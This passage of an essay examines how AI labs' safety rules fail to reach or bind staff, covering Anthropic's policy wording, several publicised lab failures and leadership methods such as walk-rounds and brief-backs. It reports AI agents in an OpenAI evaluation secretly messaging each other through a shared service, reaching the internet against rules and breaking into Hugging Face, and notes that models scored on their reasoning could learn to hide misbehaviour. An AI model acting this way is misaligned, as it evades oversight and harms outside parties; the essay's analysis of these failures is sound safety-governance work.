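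The July revision ruled out a hard case, in which AI tools merely offset a slowdown. Suppose progress without the tools would have dropped from 9× a year to 3×, and the tools bring it back to 9×. Since a 9× gain is two successive 3× gains, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. An engineer who compares this with what would have happened without the tools would say the company has crossed the threshold, while a colleague who compares it with last year would say nothing has changed.

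The current text requires progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models. The flat year meets the first condition but not the second. Anthropic reasons that if the slowdown keeps cancelling out the speed-up, there is a strong case that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and that purpose settles the case more convincingly than the word "double" does.

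All this took a little over four months and two revisions, even though the company wrote the clause about its own work. The clause still calls for judgement, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI tools, and it only has to be "plausible" that automation caused much of the doubling. Models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

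### How specific are other companies?

Most frameworks have nothing as exact as 81×. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks, and eight companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the thresholds at which a model becomes too risky. These companies tended to use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to an attacker is meaningful. No company scored above 10% for putting numbers on how well its safeguards against misuse must work. A company could do this by requiring that attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time.

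Specificity also varies a lot within a single document. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but said of its security only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon described its security over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. OpenAI set a threshold for AI that improves itself: a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. That threshold is far more useful to an evaluator than "meaningful uplift", although two evaluators could still disagree about what counts as a generational improvement.

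The scoring itself is a small example of people reading the same text differently. Two researchers made the initial assessments, two more checked them, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a criterion, even with a detailed checklist for each one. The team had time to discuss their disagreements, which an engineer in the middle of a failing test run usually doesn't.

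Staff at a company with a low score may still work from clearer rules than those in its policy, and the researchers describe the ideal behind their criteria as aspirational. But a company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so at least some of the vagueness looks avoidable. The assessment covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

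### Detailed rules or a stated purpose?

Adding detail can make a vague rule clearer, and Anthropic's first policy was fairly detailed. It specified that evaluators should use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything the model can do. It also included a sixfold safety buffer so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous.

Both requirements had problems. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. Staff can't reliably comply with a figure they don't know how to measure. A fixed figure for elicitation also encourages a literal reading, because a team could comply fully by spending exactly 1% on lazy attempts. The second version of the policy replaced both figures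 with general requirements, such as matching the effort that a real attacker would make.

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

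For future models, Anthropic has largely given up listing the required controls, which it now calls "overly rigid". Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low and lets them decide how to make it. The wording was one reason for the rewrite. Another, Anthropic said, was that a single company would struggle to meet the strictest of the old requirements while governments and competitors did little. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

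The argument against relying on a rule's purpose is that people under pressure tend to decide that the purpose permits what they already wanted to do. A team with a launch on Friday can persuade itself that the risk is low much more easily than that 3% is less than 1%. Anthropic made this point in 2024, when it wrote that setting thresholds for test results in advance helps to "avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", even if the thresholds are crude or arbitrary. The company concedes in its current policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

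Critics add that outsiders can't enforce a purpose. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, observers can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. GovAI welcomes the new Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Even so, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

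Armies have had the same argument for much longer. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target and a deadline and left the rest to them. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later recognised that he had left too much to improvisation. The American battalions also had officers who made the opposite mistake and kept to their assigned task after it had stopped making sense. The officers who did best used both the procedures and the statement of intent.

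The balance between explaining a rule's purpose and specifying its details should probably differ between the layers of a lab's rules. A public framework has to rely more on explaining its purpose, so someone credible must judge arguments about how it applies. A runbook covers machines that are already running, and its owner can correct it in an afternoon, so it can easily include detail. Adding a sentence about its purpose takes almost no effort.

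At the invented lab, the rule about significant changes could read, "Rerun the safety tests after any change to the weights, tools or permissions, because old results don't cover new abilities." This would settle the web browser question, and giving the reason would help engineers with changes nobody has thought of yet. It might still be worth asking an engineer to explain what she would do. Better wording won't fix the problem with the flagged transcripts rule, because the review needs another 133 hours. Somebody with authority over the release has to state in advance that it will be delayed if the review isn't finished.

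## What do known failures inside AI labs show about where the message was lost?

Several AI companies have broken their own safety rules in ways that later became public. Each time, the rule could have failed at a different point. It may never have reached the person who broke it, or that person may have misread it. Someone may have known the rule and overridden it, perhaps because of a deadline, or everyone may have known it but nothing in the software enforced it. The evidence is uneven. One company published a long technical report on its failure, while another case rests mostly on what people told journalists.

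### Reviews in the way of a release

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft explained in 2023 that models reaching a capability threshold defined by the two companies needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of several OpenAI employees who had warned about safety there, later gave the New York Times a second-hand account of the test, which the NZ Herald reprinted in 2024. He said that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed the test version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

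Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this at the time. He said the India tests had used no OpenAI models, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. The mention of a predecessor is puzzling, because Microsoft's own document dates the board to 2021. Both statements could be true if the board took its final form later, but then staff in 2022 may not have been sure whose approval they needed.

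Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. Windows Central relays a Wall Street Journal report that the test used GPT-4 and lacked the board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't tell the board about the test. Both accounts trace back to the same newspaper, so they probably aren't independent confirmations. But Hagey drew on insiders' accounts, so the evidence now goes beyond one former employee's word.

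The test had also produced a warning. Months before the public launch, the chatbot had insisted to a user in India that nobody would listen to him or believe him (Fortune, 2023). After the launch, when a journalist had a similarly unsettling conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the lab. Semafor criticised the company for not initially revealing the India test or what it might have learned there. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays another Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching a chatbot on the unreleased model.

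If these accounts are right, the rule had certainly reached Microsoft, which helped to write it. An override seems more likely than a misreading. The team in India could have thought that a quiet test in one country didn't count as a "first release", but that would be hard to justify when members of the public were using the product. The board's reported inaction suggests that even the people in charge of the rule gave it little weight.

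OpenAI's directors also received wrong information about the reviews. According to the summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The committee's records would presumably have shown the correct number, but the directors were relying on a summary from Altman, whose company wanted the approvals.

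OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. In 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol for its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three anonymous people cited by the Sun Journal. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. The company said that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Everyone involved seems to have understood that the tests were required, and the team did run them. But the same people had promised the tests and set the launch date, and staff could infer from the invitation that the leaders were unlikely to delay the launch for testing.

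### Who could change Grok's instructions?

xAI's chatbot Grok works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. One edit to the prompt can change the answers that millions of people get, so it matters who can make one.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

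This is the only case here in which a company said, roughly, that the rule hadn't reached somebody. That explanation isn't very satisfying, because it is a lot to expect a newcomer to pick up a company's culture, and how much they had absorbed wouldn't have mattered if the system had required a second person to approve each edit.

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes. Early on 14 May, an unnamed person edited the prompt of Grok's account on X so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI said the edit was unauthorised, broke internal policies and bypassed the review process. It promised to publish the prompts, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review.

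Someone who circumvents a review presumably knows that it exists, so this looks like an override. However, xAI didn't explain the person's motive or how the edit got through. It would help to know how many earlier edits had skipped the review. If this was the first, one person deliberately broke a rule that others followed, but if half of them had, staff were treating the review as optional when they were short of time, and the person who made the May edit may have seen it that way too.

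### When the working rule itself is wrong

At Meta, by contrast, staff could have caused the failure by following their instructions exactly. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. One passage allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children.

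Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to Reuters, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with its chief ethicist. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently and hadn't revised some other passages that Reuters had raised.

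A data worker who marked a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable would have received, understood and followed the working rule. If Meta really had a policy against such replies, somebody wrote the opposite into the working rule and several departments approved it. Otherwise, the working rule was the policy until a journalist asked about it.

The approvals make it less likely that the bad passage was one careless author's slip. But a lawyer who signs off on 200 pages may have read closely only the parts about law, and an engineer only the parts about engineering, so several people can approve a passage without much scrutiny. Outsiders can't tell which happened at Meta. Either way, quizzing staff on the document would not have revealed the problem, and better-trained staff would have applied the bad passage more reliably. To catch it, someone who knew the company's policy had to compare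 the document's examples with that policy.

### Failures that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first safety policy and, unusually, looked for its own breaches and published a list of them. The list included the tests that finished three days late and the confusion over placeholder tasks. Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations might have slightly understated what its models could do, because the evaluators hadn't used standard techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that all of these problems posed minimal risk.

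The late tests and the placeholder tasks are the clearest examples of unclear wording in these cases. The missing techniques are harder to classify. The evaluators were supposed to draw out the model's full ability and must have known about step-by-step reasoning, so this was probably a known requirement that nobody had turned into a checklist or code.

A later, more serious failure involved the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. Labs read this text for signs of misbehavior. Researchers generally want to keep it away from the code that scores the model during training, because a model scored on its reasoning could learn to make the reasoning look innocent and still behave as badly as before. Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning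 episodes. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A misunderstanding seems unlikely to have caused this failure. The people who built the training system presumably knew why the reasoning should stay hidden from the scoring code and agreed with it. But the rule depended on what one piece of software passed to another, and apparently nothing alerted them when that changed. Three models were affected, so the problem outlasted a single training run. Another training session for the engineers would have done very little, but an automatic test could look for this kind of leak, for instance by planting a marker phrase in some reasoning and checking whether the scoring code receives it.

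### The alert on 27 June

Staff did not obviously break any rules in the decision that preceded OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a check for open connections on networked machines) in the research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the sweep to an evaluation of hacking ability and found that the agents in it were using a shared software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

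The report's account of that day doesn't mention any rule the on-call staff had to go by, or give their reasons. The best clue is what OpenAI has promised since. It is developing triggers that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity calls for, and clarifying who has the right to pause or terminate an activity. If OpenAI had already had clear rules on those points, it wouldn't have needed to start on them in August, so the on-call staff were probably relying on their own judgement.

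The alert had an innocent explanation, since the responders were looking at a test of hacking ability and the models were hacking. Anyone who stopped such a test at every security alarm would hardly ever finish one. The responders should have been more worried that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but a security responder may not see why that matters. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

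OpenAI had other chances to see that the signs were connected. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the shared service, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions over two days. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

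At that point, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had seen it in May, and on-call staff had in June. The company was failing to pass information about the agents up to its leaders, rather than failing to pass a directive down to staff. A leader who knew only about the compromised service could reasonably have thought that rebuilding it had solved the problem.

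Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI has since adopted, on-call staff have to establish that an alert was a false positive to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Paged staff can now end an experiment themselves. The company is building tools to halt a whole class of evaluations at once, and to terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

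These changes would probably have helped, though it is less certain that they would have stopped the evaluation in June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But people did get an alert on 27 June, investigated it and correctly identified its source. The alert was accurate, because a port sweep had taken place. A responder could still close it within ten minutes as a "false positive" if they took that term to include activity that is normal in a hacking test.

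The planned triggers should deal with this if they list behaviours that count as serious regardless of what the test is for. OpenAI intends to include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board. In August it was still developing the triggers and separately reviewing its response to the earlier signals. It conceded that, with hindsight, some of those signals could have led it to respond sooner.

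### Drift or misunderstanding?

Accident researchers have two well-known explanations for why competent people depart from rules they know. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational scholar, developed one of them, practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He was trying to explain how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people.

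Practical drift happens when people's work slowly moves away from the written procedure. Planners write the rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on every other. On most days the units barely affect one another and the full procedure seems like a waste of time, so each unit adapts it to its own work. Nothing bad happens, and the adaptation becomes normal. When the units later do depend on one another, each assumes the others still follow the original rules. In Iraq, standing orders required fighters to check the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered it, but helicopters routinely went in first. The fighter pilots didn't expect to find friendly aircraft there.

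Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, introduced the idea of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. On earlier flights, engineers had seen damage to the seals that they hadn't expected when they designed the joint. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided the risk was acceptable and saw the next shuttle come home safely. After enough flights, they came to regard the damage as normal. Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's procedures, but their idea of what counted as a warning had shifted.

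Drift develops over months, as people who can recite a rule depart from it in small ways and go unpunished. A misunderstanding can arise on an engineer's first day, and a good explanation will correct it.

OpenAI's summer is the closest match to Vaughan's account of normalization at NASA, with warning signs in May, June and early July and evaluations that kept running after each one. But the same community at NASA repeatedly saw the damage and knowingly accepted it, whereas different people at OpenAI saw different parts of the evidence. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy", meaning the way an organisation's divisions keep information from the people who need it, fits this better. Normalization may still explain the advice given on 27 June, if the on-call staff had become used to alarms set off by hacking tests. The number of similar alerts they dismissed that spring would be good evidence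 for or against this, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

Anthropic's three-day delay happened once, so it can't be drift. It would have been a clear example if the next round had been ten days late and the one after that a month late. Anthropic disclosed the delay and, in the same revision, doubled the interval between rounds to six months. A critic could call that formally approved drift, since NASA's engineers also lowered their standards through official channels. In its defence, Anthropic gave a reason related to the quality of the tests and published it where others could object.

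The leak of models' reasoning doesn't fit either concept, because nobody was adapting a rule to make work easier. In the Microsoft and OpenAI case, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled that safety procedures there rarely seemed to slow anything down, and if a board lets one bypass go unchallenged, it can expect another. That sounds like the beginning of normalization, but his account is one person's impression. For xAI, there is no evidence of how often people skipped the review.

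Drift is a plausible explanation for two or three of these cases, but nobody has demonstrated it in any of them. Misunderstanding accounts only for Anthropic's unclear clauses. In most of the other cases, people seem to have known the rule well enough, but either someone gave another goal priority or nothing in the system enforced the rule. Giving everyone more training would therefore address the least common of these problems.

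### The failures that nobody hears about

That conclusion could easily be wrong, because the list contains only failures that somebody disclosed.

| Case | How it came to light | Where the message was probably lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | A former employee and later press reports | Overridden, or the test not regarded as a release |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023–24 | The company's own review | Unclear wording; techniques not built into the tests |
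| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Anonymous insiders | Squeezed by a launch date |
| Grok prompt, February 2025 | Users | Didn't reach a newcomer, by xAI's account; no second approval |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Users | Overridden |
| Meta's chatbot standards, 2025 | An internal document obtained by Reuters | Working rule contradicted the policy, by Meta's account |
| Reasoning visible to scoring code, 2026 | The company's system card | Known but not built into the system |
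| OpenAI's alert, June 2026 | The company's report, after the victim had disclosed the attack | No clear rule for stopping; information didn't reach leaders |

How a failure came to light is closely related to what kind of failure it was. The two cases from insiders both involve pressure or override, as one would expect, because a person who leaks a story has to know the rule, notice that someone broke it and be angry enough to call a journalist. Users found the two failures at xAI because they were visible in Grok's behaviour. A company found the unclear clauses by checking its own conduct against its own text, and nobody else could have found them.

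Failures in which a rule never reaches technical staff are the least likely to become public. An engineer who hasn't heard of the rule doesn't know she is breaking it, so she can't report herself, and her colleagues may not have heard of it either. Unless something goes visibly wrong, the breach leaves no trace, except perhaps in a log that nobody checks against the rule.

To illustrate how far this could distort the picture, suppose that labs have 100 failures in a year, 50 from misunderstanding and 50 from people overriding a rule. If 2% of the misunderstandings and 20% of the overrides become public, the public hears of 1 misunderstanding and 10 overrides. About 91% of the known cases would then be overrides, although the two causes were equally common. The table has only eight cases, chosen partly because they are well documented, so its proportions are very weak evidence of how common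 each cause is.

The number of known failures at each company is also a poor guide to which company is careful. Anthropic appears twice in the table because it published two sets of problems. A lab that never reviewed itself could have had the same problems without appearing in the table at all. If regulators and journalists treat a published list of breaches as proof of unusual carelessness, other labs will have a good reason not to compile one.

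## Can leaders find out by talking to staff?

An engineer who has never heard of a rule won't report herself for breaking it, but asking her how she runs her tests might quickly reveal that she doesn't know it. Talking to staff is easy and needs no new software, so it is probably how most leaders judge whether staff understand the rules. Leaders can visit teams, meet staff without their managers, take questions from everyone, ask people to explain a directive in their own words, or rehearse an incident with them.

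### Visiting a team

A visit works best when the leader watches people work instead of sitting through a presentation. At the invented lab, the head of research might sit beside an engineer who is about to launch a cyber test and ask her to do it as she normally would. She picks the *isolated* profile, a package fails to install, and she copies it from a colleague's machine that is online. A presentation wouldn't have included this, and he can now ask her why she didn't use the mirror.

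He could also learn nothing. People are more careful when the boss is watching, the team chooses what to show him, and he probably won't be there at two in the morning. He may not know enough about the network to notice that the package came from the wrong place.

AI labs have published no tests of leaders visiting staff, but hospitals have tested such visits in randomised studies. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) randomly split 23 units of a large teaching hospital into 11 that an executive visited three times, about four weeks apart, and 12 that carried on as usual. The executives promised confidentiality and asked about near misses and ways the system kept failing staff. The visits brought to light some rules that people weren't following, including a policy on ordering medication and a programme to prevent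 falls.

The visits made little difference to the units as a whole. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.3 on a 100-point scale of attitudes to safety, and nurses in the control units averaged 77.9, though a study of 23 units could easily have missed a modest effect. Nurses who had attended a session scored 81.0, against 74.9 for nurses in the control units who hadn't. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the rounds improved the attitudes of those who took part, but attendance was not random. For example, the executives came only during the day, so the night shift mostly missed them.

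A larger study found that visits could make things slightly worse. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, randomly chose 24 American hospitals to run an 18-month programme, and 20 completed it. Senior managers each spent half an hour to two hours watching work in one area, such as an intensive care unit. They also held safety meetings there, then chose which problems to solve. Nurses rated whether quality and safety were improving, on a five-point scale, before and after the programme. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 areas with the programme and stayed at 3.8 in 138 comparable areas elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between the hospitals, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme lowered the rating by 0.17 points.

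That drop is small, and it is based on nurses' opinions because the hospitals wouldn't share their data on safety incidents. Only 39% of the staff surveyed answered the second time. The nurses' ratings may also have fallen because the programme made them notice more problems, in which case the lower ratings might be more accurate.

Tucker's explanation, in Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014), is that visits backfire when they raise expectations that managers don't meet. The average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11, so staff saw nothing done about eight problems they had pointed out. Areas did better if more of the problems they solved were easy, or if a senior manager was responsible for getting problems fixed. Solving the most serious problems made no detectable difference. These comparisons are weaker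 evidence than the main result because the hospitals chose what to fix, and the comparison of easy and serious problems covers only 24 areas.

Visits had a better effect at a Latin American bank. In *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around*, Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran (2019) found that branches became 10% more productive at selling around the time of a manager's visit. One of the researchers, quoted in Newman's *The Value of MBWA for Students to Consider*, thinks the visits motivated employees and sees no sign that they worked through monitoring or learning. A similar effect at an AI lab might mean that engineers take more care for a short time after a visit without understanding the rule any better.

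None of these studies measured whether staff understood their instructions or whether what the visitors learned was accurate. But they suggest that a leader who asks staff to report problems should first make sure someone has time to fix them.

### Without the manager in the room

In a skip-level meeting, a leader talks to people two or more levels down without their manager present. These meetings are one of the few ways to find out where a message got lost. The head of research could ask a team lead what he told his team about the offline rule, then ask four engineers on that team what they heard. If the lead says he explained how to get an exception but none of the four knows exceptions exist, the message probably got lost between him and them.

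But with only four people in the room, the lead can easily guess who complained. Engineers may also cover for a lead they like, or present a quarrel about workload as a safety problem if they dislike him. The leader can also cause trouble by answering questions on the spot. If he tells the four that a short connection to download a package is fine, they have a different rule from the rest of the team, and their lead doesn't know about it.

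An open question session lets anyone ask the leadership anything. If three people from different teams ask whether bug-finding exercises count as cyber tests, the directive is unclear and needs rewriting. A session in which nobody asks about the directive is much harder to interpret.

Suppose that five people in the audience know that a team has been running cyber tests with the network block turned off, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one of them does is

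1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

so 59% of the time the leader hears nothing. If she thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such a problem, the silence should only bring her down to

(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5) ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. If each of the five had a 50% chance of speaking, the same silence would bring her down to about 3%. The numbers are invented, and real people don't decide independently, because one curt answer from the stage can put off everybody who was about to raise a hand. But a leader who doesn't know how willing her staff are to speak can't tell what their silence means.

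### Why people keep quiet

Researchers who study why employees stay silent usually give two main reasons. Employees fear what will happen to them if they speak up, or they think speaking up won't change anything.

The nurses' answers in the study by Thomas and colleagues suggest that the second reason matters a lot. Among those who hadn't attended a session with an executive, 90% said they knew the proper channels for questions about patient safety, but only 61% believed that management would act on their suggestions, and about 54% agreed that senior leaders listened to them. A hospital that asked only whether staff knew how to raise a concern would have missed these doubts about management.

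About a third of the nurses also agreed that staff frequently disregarded the rules of their clinical area. The share was almost the same whether or not they had attended a session, although those who had attended thought better of their leaders on most other questions. So talking to staff can improve their opinion of a leader without making much difference to whether they follow the rules.

Technical staff at an AI lab may have further reasons for silence. A security engineer who sees something odd in a test may assume that the researchers already know about it, and the researchers may assume the same about security. Secrecy could also keep them quiet. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* mentions that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information. The article doesn't connect the dismissals with raising safety concerns, but colleagues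 who don't know the details might become cautious about discussing anything sensitive, even with people allowed to hear it.

### Asking for the rule back

A manager who asks "Is that clear?" will nearly always hear yes. In a brief-back, the person who will carry out an instruction instead explains, at the manager's request, what they will do and why, in their own words.

At the invented lab, a manager might say to an engineer, "You're launching the new hacking tests on Thursday. How will you set up the network, and what are you trying to prevent?"

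One engineer answers, "Cyber evaluations run without internet access, so I'll use the *isolated* profile." Her answer is correct, but she could have read it off the runbook while the leader was talking. She hasn't answered the second half of the question, so he still doesn't know whether she understands the rule's purpose.

Another engineer says, "I'll use the *isolated* profile, because this model might be able to break into real machines and we don't want it to reach any. I'm a bit worried about the mirror, since that's online itself, so I'll check with infrastructure first. If a package is missing overnight, I'll let the run crash and fix it in the morning." She has explained why the rule exists, used that reason to find a weak point the runbook doesn't mention, and planned what to do if the rule holds up her work.

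The manager should then ask both of them about something the runbook doesn't cover, such as a test whose answers aren't on the internet. If the first engineer thinks she could safely run that test with an internet connection, she probably believes the rule is only meant to prevent cheating, and he can correct her before Thursday. The follow-up question matters because the officers in the Army experiment had also briefed back their plans, yet they still often missed their superior's intent when something unexpected happened.

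The manager can also make a brief-back go wrong. A manager who has misunderstood the rule will accept wrong answers and tell staff to change right ones. Asking straight after explaining the rule mostly tests short-term memory. If the manager asks a whole team at once, the second person can copy the first. Staff who have to do this for every minor rule will soon learn a stock answer that satisfies the manager.

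Brief-backs also take time. Spending ten minutes with each of 300 engineers would take 50 hours of managers' time and another 50 hours of the engineers' time. That seems well worth it for a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the internet, but not for a rule about naming files.

Even the second engineer's answer describes only what she intends to do. The on-call engineer who opened a connection for ten minutes because his results were due could have sincerely given the same answer that afternoon.

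### Rehearsing an incident

A rehearsal gets closer to that moment. In the simplest kind, an organiser writes a scenario in advance, gathers the people who would really be on call around a table, and reveals the events one at a time. At the invented lab, the scenario might start with an alert at two in the morning that a cyber test is scanning other machines. After the group has discussed this, the organiser adds that agents in separate tests have been leaving each other messages. At each step she asks the group what they would do, whom they would phone, and whether they are allowed to stop the test.

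Disagreement about the last question would be a very useful finding. If two engineers think they need a director's permission and a third thinks that anyone on call can stop a run, the lab has found a gap in its rules in a single afternoon. OpenAI seems to have had a gap like this when its staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. The group can also call the director's number to check whether anyone answers.

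Everybody taking part in a rehearsal knows that something is wrong, whereas on a real night most alerts are harmless. Nobody loses a week of results by stopping an imaginary test, either, and if the director is sitting in, people will probably choose the cautious option more often than they would alone. An organiser can make participants less sure that something is wrong by including some scenarios in which the right decision is to let the test run, but she can't include a warning sign that nobody at the lab has thought of.

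### Warnings that did reach the top

All of these methods assume that leaders need help to hear what staff know, but at OpenAI some staff had told them. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

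The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well documented. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees, who spoke anonymously. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took any security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues, and had slowed some of its AI development. His quoted comments don't mention the e-mails.

The warning may have seemed less convincing at the time than it does in hindsight. Executives at a large lab presumably receive many such messages, and outsiders don't know how many of the others were mistaken. The employees were worried about monitoring in general, so their e-mails are consistent with OpenAI's statement that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the agents' message board.

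Still, these employees had understood the risk and told the people with the power to act on it. An employee who raises a safety concern and gets a reply about the release date learns that the company ranks the date higher, and may not write again. A few months later, the executives could mistake that silence for agreement.

Other staff describe similar experiences over a much longer period. Five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said employees had been taking security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of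 its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights.

Some evidence suggests that leaders do hear and act on staff concerns. In August, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. On 28 September, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which Frenkel and colleagues attribute to security concerns raised by its researchers. The process should work this way, with staff reporting problems even when they are expensive to address, and leaders acting on them. But both decisions came after the Hugging Face attack, when the company was under intense scrutiny, so they don't show that leaders would have acted on the same concerns in the spring.

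### What people say when they leave

David Robinson almost certainly understood OpenAI's safety framework, because he helped draft it. He spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

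Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He thinks this guarantees occasional failures, which will get worse as models become more capable. In Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he describes his former colleagues as smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but he thinks a company rushing from one launch to the next can't take enough care. He would like AI firms to work more like nuclear power plants.

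OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had recently done both. Robinson argues that a company should prevent such failures in advance, and citing pauses made after incidents doesn't really answer that.

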